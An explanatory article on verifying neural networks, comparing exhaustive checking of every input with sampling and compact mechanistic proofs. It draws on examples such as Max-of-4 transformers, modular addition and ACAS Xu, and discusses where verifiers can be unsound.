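# Checking every input versus sampling inputs when verifying neural networks

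## What is being claimed when a neural network is called verified?

Neural network verification is the attempt to establish whether a trained neural network does what its users need. The network's behaviour comes from numbers tuned on examples during training, not from rules a programmer wrote, so reading the code does not reveal how it will respond to a new input. If the network is small enough, one can run it on every possible input and check the answers. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has far too many inputs for that, so claims about its behaviour rest on samples, on proofs that cover many inputs at once, or on estimates computed from the network's internal numbers. People use "verified" fairly loosely for all of these methods, although the results establish quite different things.

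### The network, its inputs and the specification

Mathematically, a trained network is a fixed function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) bases its definitions on a simple design in which the function is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In one of the survey's examples, a layer of three units receives the input (0, 1) and computes totals of 1, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1.

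Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Most of these models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and then mix information between positions in the text, in proportions that depend on the tokens. The network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and separate software uses those scores to pick the next token, often partly at random. The usual unit for measuring this computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored to limited precision.

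Verifying a network requires an input space and a specification. The input space is the set of all inputs the network could receive in the setting under study. The specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of a specification as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Whenever the precondition holds, the postcondition must hold too. The paper's example is ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the angle between them, and returns one of five pieces of advice. Under one of its specifications, the advice must not be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead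 and approaching.

That specification does not include how often aircraft meet head-on. An input distribution supplies this information by assigning a probability to each input or region of inputs. Only some claims about a network need a distribution.

### Three claims that share one word

The strongest thing "verified" can mean is that the specification holds for every input in a stated set. This is a universal claim. In the notation of Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, it reads:

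∀x ∈ C: h(x) > 0

The sign ∀ means "for every", x is an input, ∈ means "in", and C is the set of inputs that the claim covers. The function h runs the network on x and reduces the output to one number, which is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. For a network that sorts images into classes, h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. C can be the whole input space, but it is often much smaller. Much of the verification literature concerns local robustness, where C contains only the inputs within a small distance of one given input, such as a photograph and all its slightly altered copies.

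An average claim is about a rate instead:

Pr[h(x) > 0] ≥ b, where x ∼ D

Here Pr stands for probability, x ∼ D means x is a random draw from the input distribution D, and b is the promised rate, for instance 0.99. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version, in which the expected value of some score is at least b. The two versions are equivalent if the score is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. An average claim can be proved, but more often it comes from a random sample. It then carries a confidence bound, which is a limit computed by a procedure that gives a correct limit in a stated share of repetitions.

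Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argued in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that universal robustness is too strong a demand, because practical networks are unlikely to meet it and verifiers are unlikely to be able to confirm it. They proposed requiring robustness with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated failure rate. Their argument relies on the observation that real-world inputs come from distributions with no adversary behind them, and the choice between the two claims depends largely on whether that is true of the case at hand. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent for a camera that counts cars, but at the same rate a service that answers a billion requests a day will fail a thousand times a day. If somebody profits from those failures and can choose the inputs, the rate under D does not reliably predict how often that person will succeed. A universal claim holds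 for every input in C, no matter who picks it.

A universal claim over C implies an average claim with b = 1 for any distribution D over inputs in C. If C is finite, the average claim implies the universal claim only when b is exactly 1 and D gives every member of C a nonzero probability.

The weakest claim is that somebody searched for a failure and did not find one. A standard search method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in C and repeatedly nudges the input in a direction that lowers h. If it reaches an input where h(x) is zero or less, the universal claim is false. A search that finds no such input is much less conclusive. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) say in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that when their own method, which estimates the probability of a violation, finds a violation, this proves that one exists, but finding none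 yields only a statistical estimate.

Zhou and colleagues showed that attacks can miss failures that exist, so finding none doesn't prove there are none. They trained 26 small networks, each to give wrong answers at ten chosen inputs and right answers everywhere nearby. Each input had only 10 to 75 numbers. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with a second package that combines several attacks. Of the 260 planted failures, 206 escaped every attack. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted failures were extremely close to inputs that the network got right, which helps explain why the attacks missed them. Because the training deliberately hid the failures, this result doesn't estimate how often attacks miss failures in ordinary networks.

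Published figures sometimes combine two of these claims in one number. "Certified accuracy of 87%" on a set of test images means that 87% of the images each have a proof that covers every small alteration of that image. Each proof supports a universal claim about one small region. The 87% is an average over the test images and does not guarantee anything about an image that is not close to one of them.

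### When every input can have its turn

Whether exhaustive enumeration (running the network on every possible input and recording each result) is feasible depends on how many inputs there are. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on all the rest, so the test score involved no sampling.

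The number of possible token sequences is also a product, with one factor for each position. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 make 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, few enough that Gross and colleagues could still run small transformers on all of them. They estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴, which a processor doing 10¹³ a second finishes in about 14 seconds. For sequences of twenty tokens from the same vocabulary, they estimate about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

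Real vocabularies are far larger. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A machine that ran a billion prompts every second would need about 10³⁸ seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer's speed would have to double almost sixteen times to check all prompts one token longer in the same time.

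| Input space | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers from 0 to 112 | 113² | 12,769 |
| 4 tokens, vocabulary of 64 | 64⁴ | 16,777,216 |
| 20 tokens, vocabulary of 64 | 64²⁰ | about 10³⁶ |
| 10 tokens, vocabulary of 50,257 | 50,257¹⁰ | about 10⁴⁷ |
| 5 measurements, 32 bits each | 2¹⁶⁰ | about 10⁴⁸ |
| Greyscale image, 28 × 28 pixels, 256 shades | 256⁷⁸⁴ | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| 1,024 tokens, vocabulary of 50,257 | 50,257¹⁰²⁴ | about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ |

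ACAS Xu, the network in the row with five measurements, is small, but if each measurement is a 32-bit number, it has more possible inputs than there are ten-token prompts. The size of a network doesn't determine how many possible inputs it has.

### Four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts: a set of inputs (or a distribution over them), a specification, an inference from the evidence to the claim, and a match between the network that was checked and the one in use. Any one of these can fail even when the other three are sound.

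The input set usually stands in for the inputs a network will meet in use, which in most cases, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, have no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each training example. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, objects that such regions bound the size of a change to an image, while the changes a real camera faces come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Claims about averages have a similar weakness, since the distribution they assume may not be the one that holds in practice. Even the set of 12,769 additions omits some possible inputs. The network's vocabulary also contains an equals sign, so someone could feed it three equals signs in a row, but the count leaves that input out because the setting excludes it.

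A network can provably satisfy a precise specification that is itself wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a network for reading handwritten digits that had a certified accuracy of 87%. For each certified image, a proof guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. However, changes of that size can turn one digit into another. When the researchers altered images by hand within the limit, the network agreed with human readers on only 12% of them. When they used an automated method, it agreed on 60%. These images were designed to turn one digit into another, so the figures show what deliberate alteration can produce, not how often the network would err in ordinary use. The proof still held, because the specification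 required the network to keep its answer even on images where the correct answer had changed.

A verifier, a program that tries to prove claims about a network, is sound if everything it reports as true is true. Mathematics is supposed to guarantee this, but verifiers are complicated software, and Zhou and colleagues planted hidden failures in networks mainly to test them. Three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly reported that some of the regions with planted failures had none. The first two shared a code library that assumed that when a network averages over small windows of an image, each window starts where the last one ended. When the windows overlapped, the library gave wrong results without warning. Its developers have since fixed it. Such errors are hard to notice without planted failures. In the field's 2023 competition, Marabou reported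 success on every instance of one benchmark and no competitor could produce a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a version of SoundnessBench among its benchmarks for this reason.

A network can behave differently when it runs on a computer than it does in the verifier's analysis. Most verifiers work on a converted copy of the network and reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In standard double precision, the result is 0 if the machine works from left to right and rounds down, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Graphics processors split sums among many parallel units, so the order can vary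 from one run to the next. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already argued that a verifier which does not model rounding correctly or conservatively gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs. Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested wrongly passed them. Such a network behaves well in exact arithmetic but can behave very differently on a particular machine.

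These networks were sabotaged. In a network built by an honest developer, rounding errors will usually be too small to change an answer. They matter most for inputs very near the border between two answers, or where an attacker can supply the weights. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for a machine whose order of operations varies at random. Networks that compute in whole numbers avoid the ordering problem, but they need their own verification methods.

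## What does running a network on every possible input establish?

To settle a claim about every possible input by exhaustive enumeration, the tester lists the inputs, runs the network on each one, compares the output with the specification and records any failures. If the list is complete and the comparison is correct, finding no failures proves the claim, and finding even one refutes it.

The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as the network's answer, because two answers may share the top score. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) checked small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without any training. One plays tic-tac-toe and gives several moves the same top score in 33 of 694 positions. The researchers followed every tied move, and the network lost none of the resulting 1,264 games. When software picks outputs partly at random,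 as chatbots usually do, one run per input is not enough, and the tester should record the scores themselves.

### Counting every error in Max-of-4

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest, a task called Max-of-4. They trained each network on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 that exist, and then ran the networks on every sequence. Their proof that this brute-force check gives the true accuracy takes one line, because the true accuracy is defined as the accuracy over all sequences, so all the effort goes into the computation.

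The average accuracy was 0.9992, or about 13,400 wrong answers per network. The tester knows exactly which sequences these are, so anyone can examine them. But accuracy varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, or about 25,000 sequences, which is more than the average number of errors. With a spread that wide, at least one network must make more than 50,000 errors, so each network needs its own count.

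Recording whether the network is right takes one bit per sequence, so the whole table fits in about two megabytes. The network's accuracy under any input distribution is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs it gets right. If the distribution changes, the tester can redo the sum without running the network again. The table also covers the worst case, in which an attacker chooses the input, because it shows whether any input makes the network fail.

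Running every input also gives the failure rate in any subgroup, which a high average accuracy can hide. Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the part of the network that copies a number to the output reliably favours the right number only when that number is above about 6. All four numbers are 6 or less in 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences, about one in 7,000. A random test of 10,000 sequences would include one or two of them. A network that got all 2,401 wrong and everything else right would still have an accuracy of 99.986%.

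A network can pass thousands of checks and still make errors on other inputs. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026), researchers trained networks to judge whether a proposed result was correct for two n-bit numbers. They accepted a network only once it made no errors on a fixed set of checks covering more than 23,000 pairs of numbers. They then tested 150 accepted networks at each size on further pairs. One network made errors at 8 bits, 10 did at 10 bits and 44 did at 12 bits. The ten faulty networks at 10 bits had no errors in common, so a test built from one network's failures would not have caught the others. With 8-bit numbers, there are only 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

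*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines a program, extracted from a transformer, that counts how often each value appears in its input. The program scored 100% on a sampled test set, but a formal verifier found inputs that it got wrong. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, the retrained models answered every input in the checked domain correctly.

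### Using the list of failures as a repair

Once the tester has a complete list of failures, software can intercept them. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The original system looks up its advice in a table that takes up at least four gigabytes, too much for the computers on board, so the researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table. Forty networks give turning advice, with 53,792 possible inputs each. Nine more give advice on climbing and descending, with 4,053,465 possible inputs each.

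The researchers ran every network on every input and stored each failure, with the correct advice, in a lookup table. The software checks this table first and runs the network only if the input is missing. On average the turning networks handle 99.65% of their inputs correctly and the climbing networks 97.77%, and the lookup table covers the rest. The turning system now needs about 5 megabytes and the climbing system about 230. The researchers used no separate test data because the networks only had to compress a known table, not generalise to unseen inputs. With badly trained networks, the system would have been just as correct but would have needed a larger lookup table.

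This guarantee covers only the points on a grid. Real distances and angles vary continuously, so the software rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before it looks up the advice. Checking every grid point doesn't establish whether that advice also suits an aircraft halfway between two of them.

### What makes a complete result out of date

A Max-of-4 network has learned position information for exactly four tokens, so it cannot take a fifth. Many other networks accept longer inputs, and being correct on every short input does not guarantee that they are correct on longer ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' suite includes a network that finds shortest paths in a graph, a set of points joined by edges. It passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but it gives wrong answers for every distance above 4,096. Because edge lengths run from 1 to 5, no distance in a graph of 200 points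 can exceed 995. Running the network on every such graph would therefore have found no errors.

A network can pass on every input and still be wrong if the specification is wrong, a limit that applies to any proof. Another network in the suite gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. Its first version contained a 4 where there should have been a 5, and enumeration showed that all of its answers were off by one day. If the specification had contained the same mistake, all of the roughly 292,000 dates would have passed. Saving the network's outputs, and not just the passes and failures, lets the tester repeat the comparison against a corrected specification without rerunning the network.

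The result also applies only to one exact set of weights. Further training, compression or a corrupted file produces a different network, whose outputs may not match the old table. Testing a sample of inputs is a risky substitute for rerunning them all. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights in their networks, 567 of the changes caused errors in a network that had been exact, and tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of these.

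Differences in arithmetic are a subtler problem. Enumeration runs the real network on a real machine, so it avoids the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited in verifiers. However, testers usually run thousands of inputs together for speed, while the network in use may receive them one at a time. Changing the batch size or processor model can change the order of addition, which can reverse the ranking of two answers with nearly equal scores. It is safest to enumerate with the same hardware, software and batch size as in actual use.

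Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a condition under which the order of addition cannot affect the result. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. (By coincidence, 2²⁴ is also the number of Max-of-4 sequences.) Suppose that all the inputs and weights are whole numbers, and that the absolute values of the terms each unit adds never total more than 2²⁴. Then no partial sum needs rounding, so every order gives the same answer, and running the network on every input is a proof for any order of addition. The same argument works for short binary fractions such as 3/8, if they are counted in units of the smallest fraction.

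The proof no longer holds if the hardware switches to shorter number formats, as AI chips often do to save time. The shortest-path network starts at 4,096 and subtracts distances. A common 16-bit format can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. If the first step has length 5, the result should be 4,091, which the machine cannot store, so the network is already wrong.

Training almost never produces such tidy weights. For an ordinary trained network, the tester can compare the gap between the top two scores with a bound on the rounding error. If the gap exceeds the bound for every input, the answers hold whatever order the arithmetic is done in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a related check on a network that reads Roman numerals and has weights such as 0.01. Its total error was at most 0.0088 on all 3,999 numerals, and the error would have to reach 0.5 to change an answer.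 Gross and colleagues left the effects of rounding on their proofs to future work.

### Why the answers are right

A complete table shows a network's output for every input, but not how the network computes it. The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difference well, because the researchers had both the full results and an explanation of how the networks produced them.

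The main network fitted all of its training pairs, and its average test loss was so low that it must have answered every test pair correctly too. On each input, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, so a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69. One error among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would have raised the average loss to at least 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the average was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

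Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method from the weights. The network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113. Its later layers use the standard trigonometric formulas to turn the cosines and sines of a and b into those of a + b. For each candidate answer c, the score is then a weighted sum of terms of the form

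cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with one term for each of five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.99. If all five terms have equal weight, its total score is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

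To test this explanation, the researchers removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it.

Two networks that give the same answer to every input can work differently inside. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a test from earlier work to distinguish "clock" networks from "pizza" networks, both of which do modular addition. The score of the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between the two numbers in a pizza network, but hardly at all in a clock network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each unit during training, and the random starting weights largely determine which one dominates.

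A table full of wrong answers can be just as uninformative about the weights. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained on heavily mislabelled sums got 0.40% of answers right. The researchers extracted the periodic pattern from those weights and built cleaned-up networks around it, which got 95.8% right. Similarly, a general method formed in Nanda and colleagues' network between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while test results stayed poor. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

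The explanation adds no certainty about the 12,769 sums. A lookup table with the same answers would meet the specification equally well. The explanation is also approximate, since the five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the scores, so it is weaker evidence of correctness than the full count. It is most useful for purposes beyond checking these sums, such as predicting which inputs are risky or building proofs that take less computation than running every input.

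### How the cost grows, and how symmetry cuts it

The time needed to check every input is the number of possible inputs multiplied by the time for one run. One 32-bit input variable has about 4.3 billion possible values, and two have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations. At a million runs per second, checking them all would take 72 minutes for one variable and about 585,000 years for two. The full-scale version of the turning system that Christensen and colleagues studied would have about 1.2 billion possible inputs per network, so checking each network would take 20 minutes at that speed.

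Longer sequences have the same effect. The table adds Gross and colleagues' estimates for five and ten tokens to those for four and twenty, with the same vocabulary of 64 and processor speed of 10¹³ FLOPs per second.

| Tokens in the sequence | Number of sequences | FLOPs for one network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ | 14 seconds |
| 5 | about 1.1 billion | 2⁵⁴ | 30 minutes |
| 10 | about 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 245,000 years |
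| 20 | about 10³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 10²⁴ years |

Gross and colleagues stopped checking every input at four tokens and estimated the accuracy of their longer-sequence networks from samples. A larger vocabulary also increases the number of inputs more when sequences are longer. Doubling it multiplies the number of four-token sequences by 16 and the number of ten-token sequences by 1,024.

A tester can run one input on behalf of many if the network's answer and the correct answer are both the same for all of them. One network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked picks a route for a 32-bit network address. Its weights for 12 of the bits are exactly zero, so those bits cannot affect its answer, and no route in the specification depends on them either. Running the 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of the other 20 bits therefore checked the network on all 4.3 billion addresses, in 23 seconds. If a route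 in the specification had depended on one of the ignored bits, the network would have been wrong for some addresses, and the shorter list could have missed them.

Max-of-4 looks like an equally good candidate, because the largest of four numbers does not depend on their order. The last token is special because the network gives its answer there, but the first three might be interchangeable. There are 45,760 ways to choose three numbers from 64 when repeats are allowed and order is ignored. With 64 choices for the last token, that makes 2,928,640 cases, 5.7 times fewer than before. To recover the average accuracy, the tester would weight each case by the number of ways to order its first three numbers, which is six if they all differ, three if two are equal and one if all are the same.

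A symmetric task does not guarantee a symmetric network. Training gives each position its own set of numbers, and nothing forces the first three sets to be equal. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention part of their networks, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This tiny change means that position affects some answers.

The tester would have to prove from the trained weights that reordering the first three tokens never changes whether an answer is right. One way is to calculate the largest effect that position could have and show that it is smaller than the gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Wherever the gap is too small, the tester runs all the orderings. A developer could instead sort the first three numbers before the network receives them, so that only 2,928,640 inputs can ever reach it.

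## How can a proof cover every input without running each one?

A single argument can settle many cases. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, one can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b), without listing any even numbers. A similar proof about a neural network has to use the network's weights, because two networks of the same design can behave differently. Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for their Max-of-4 networks. They had also run these networks on every sequence, so they could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the exact accuracy. They call a proof compact if checking it takes far less computation than running every input.

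### A program and an argument about it

Each proof consists of a program and an argument about that program. The program, B, reads the weights of a network M and returns a number. The argument shows that for every network of this design, whatever its weights,

B(M) ≤ accuracy of M

Mathematicians need to check the argument only once. After that, running B on a network's weights gives a sound bound, which the true accuracy cannot fall below. The researchers design B around a theory of how the network works. If the theory is wrong, the bound will be low, but it will still hold.

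A program that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality with no computation, but its bound is vacuous, meaning too loose to be informative. Running the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 programs: one that runs every sequence, one they call cubic, and 100 variants of a design that uses less computation. They measured a proof's length by the number of FLOPs its program uses, because the written argument is tiny by comparison.

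The argument assumes exact arithmetic. For the guarantee to hold on a real machine, one would have to subtract from the bound an allowance for rounding in B and another for rounding in the network. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could supply both.

### How the network finds the largest number

The Max-of-4 networks are simpler than most transformers. Each has 8,320 weights and a single layer with one attention head, which mixes information between positions. They have no MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block of units with an activation function such as the ReLU that most transformers have in every layer.

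The network gives its answer at the last position, and information reaches that position by three paths. The attention path sets how much weight each of the four tokens receives. The copying path turns each token into 64 contributions, one to the score of each possible answer. The direct path adds a contribution from the last token alone, without attention. Apart from small effects of position, the score of answer j is

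score(j) = Σ αᵢ · copy(tᵢ, j) + direct(t₄, j)

where t₁ to t₄ are the tokens and αᵢ is the attention weight of tᵢ. The network computes these weights with a function called softmax. It raises e to the power of each token's attention score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

In the trained networks, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of the last token. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is 1 smaller. In the sequence 12, 50, 47, 20, the 50 gets 97.6% of the attention and the 47 gets nearly all the rest. The copying path then puts the score for 50 about 22 points ahead of the other answers on average. The direct path contributes only about 2.5 points.

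Sequences whose numbers are close together are harder to prove correct. In 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 gets only 53% of the attention, so the answer depends on exactly what the three 49s contribute to each score. A proof that takes little compute has to leave out such details, so it can easily fail on these sequences even if the network answers correctly.

### The cubic proof

The cubic proof is named for the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It groups sequences by their largest number, their last number and how many of the first three numbers are smaller than the largest. Within each group, the program tests only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

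The sequence [10, 30, 50, 20] has four distinct numbers, so it is not pure. Its two pure relatives are [10, 10, 50, 20] and [30, 30, 50, 20]. If the network gets both right, it must also get the original right.

To see why, pick any wrong answer j. For each token, let v be the number of points by which it favours j over the correct answer, 50, and let w be e to the power of its attention score. The total advantage that attention gives j is the sum of all the products w·v divided by the sum of all the w. The 50 and the 20 contribute the same amounts in all three sequences, say p to the top of this fraction and q to the bottom. Using w₁ and v₁ for the number 10, and w₂ and v₂ for the number 30, the three advantages are:

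- 10, 10, 50, 20: (p + 2w₁v₁) / (q + 2w₁)
- 30, 30, 50, 20: (p + 2w₂v₂) / (q + 2w₂)
- 10, 30, 50, 20: (p + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / (q + w₁ + w₂)

The numerators of the first two fractions add up to twice the numerator of the third, and the denominators add up to twice its denominator. A fraction formed this way always lies between the two it came from, just as 4/6 lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The direct path adds the same amount to all three, because the last number is the same. So if j loses to 50 in both pure sequences, it also loses in the mixed one. Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax and prove a version that allows for the effects of position.

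They also explain why a cruder version fails. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so one could assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful token. But then the largest number would get no attention, the network would always be wrong, and the bound would be 0%. The proof has to use the fact that the weights come from softmax, which always gives the largest number some attention.

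The order of the numbers also matters a little, since some positions attract slightly more attention than others. Gross and colleagues proved that when positions are ranked by the attention they attract, the worst order always keeps equal numbers together in the ranking, so only two orders need checking. This avoids very few checks with four tokens, but with twenty there can be 92,378 ways to arrange two numbers over the first nineteen positions. Position also slightly changes what the network copies, and the program accounts for this by adding the worst case. The resulting combination may not match any real sequence, but the effect is small enough that this weakens the proof only a little.

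The program then counts the sequences the network must get right. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and two of the first three positions hold smaller numbers. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. The program runs 50 tests, one with each number from 0 to 49 as the repeated number. If 48 and 49 fail and the rest pass, the network must be right on all 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences whose two smaller numbers are both below 48. The program counts the other 588 as wrong, although the network may well get many of them right.

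Over all groups, this comes to about 179,000 tests for 16.8 million sequences. Each test takes little compute because the program multiplies the weights into five tables at the start, then only combines entries from them. Gross and colleagues estimate the total at 2²⁵ FLOPs, or about 34 million, compared with 2⁴⁷ for running every sequence.

On average, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531, while the true accuracy is 0.9992. Each network therefore correctly answers, on average, about 770,000 sequences that the proof doesn't cover.

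This guarantee is stronger than an average alone, because the program counts a sequence as correct only if the argument proves that it is. The proof therefore holds for every input in some 95% of the input space, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who picks inputs from the other 5%. If the input distribution changes, reweighting the groups gives a bound for the new distribution.

The method is most useful where running every sequence is impossible. Gross and colleagues applied the cubic proof to networks that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and it guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. The proofs took less than two minutes, even for 20 numbers. They estimate from samples that the true accuracy of the 20-number networks is about 99.5%. The 88.4% guarantee is lower, but it doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled.

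### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

Computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size is manageable for 64 tokens. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the cube is about 10¹⁴, while the square is about 2.5 × 10⁹. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that don't require checking every combination of three tokens. Their "sub-cubic" programs process two tokens at a time and use the worst case for the third.

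One saving comes from how steeply attention rises with the size of a number. In the network examined most closely, a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points before attention scales this down. About 13 points remain if that number is just below the largest, 1.1 if it is three below, and 0.3 if it is four below. The largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points, so numbers beyond a short gap below it hardly affect the result. The program replaces all of these with the worst one and counts any sequence with a number inside the gap as wrong. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and this step gives up about 6.9% of sequences.

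Someone has to find suitable gaps first, and the obvious method takes longer than running every sequence, although the researchers think it would be easy to speed up. The length of the proof includes only the work of storing and checking the gaps, not the work of finding them.

Assuming the worst about two quantities separately can also combine cases that never occur together. Suppose the network is right whenever f + g is positive, where f and g both depend on a token y that can be A or B. Each also varies slightly with a second token of its own.

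| y | Values of f | Values of g | Average of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 11 | −9 or −7 | −8 |
| B | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 |

The lowest possible total is 10 − 9 = 1, so the network is always right. A program that minimises f and g separately gets 1 for f, from B, and −9 for g, from A. Their sum, −8, is too low to prove that the network is always right, and no input produces it. The "mean+diff" trick first adds the average of g to f for each value of y, and the lowest result is 10 − 8 = 2. The trick then subtracts the most that g can fall below its average, which is 1, and gets the correct minimum of 1. It works well when a quantity depends much more on the shared token than on the other one.

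A proof can also save computation by replacing a large table with a simpler approximation. The attention table has 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number that can receive attention. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, rewrites the table as a sum of patterns, each formed by multiplying one column by one row. In these networks, the largest pattern is about 620 times the size of the next. It is nearly the same in every row and rises steadily from column to column, which matches the finding that larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is. Two lists of 64 numbers can therefore closely approximate all 4,096 entries. This is called a low-rank approximation, and the proof still has to bound the error it introduces.

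The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

| Program | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 (exact) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Low-rank attention, cruder error bound | 2²² | 0.284 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank direct path, cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |
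| Cheapest method for both paths | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

The best sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth as much compute as the cubic one, but its guarantee drops from 95% to 70%. Without the mean+diff trick, the guarantee is half as high for the same compute. The worst result in the table amounts to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million, which is vacuous in practice. The low-rank programs don't save any FLOPs here. Their compute grows more slowly, but that would help only with larger vocabularies.

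### Why small errors become vacuous bounds

Researchers often test a theory about a network by ablation. They overwrite the parts the theory treats as unimportant, usually with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and see whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation", which uses the most damaging values possible. If the network still gives the right answer, the real values can't make it fail either. This test is much harsher than ordinary ablation because it includes values that may never occur on any input.

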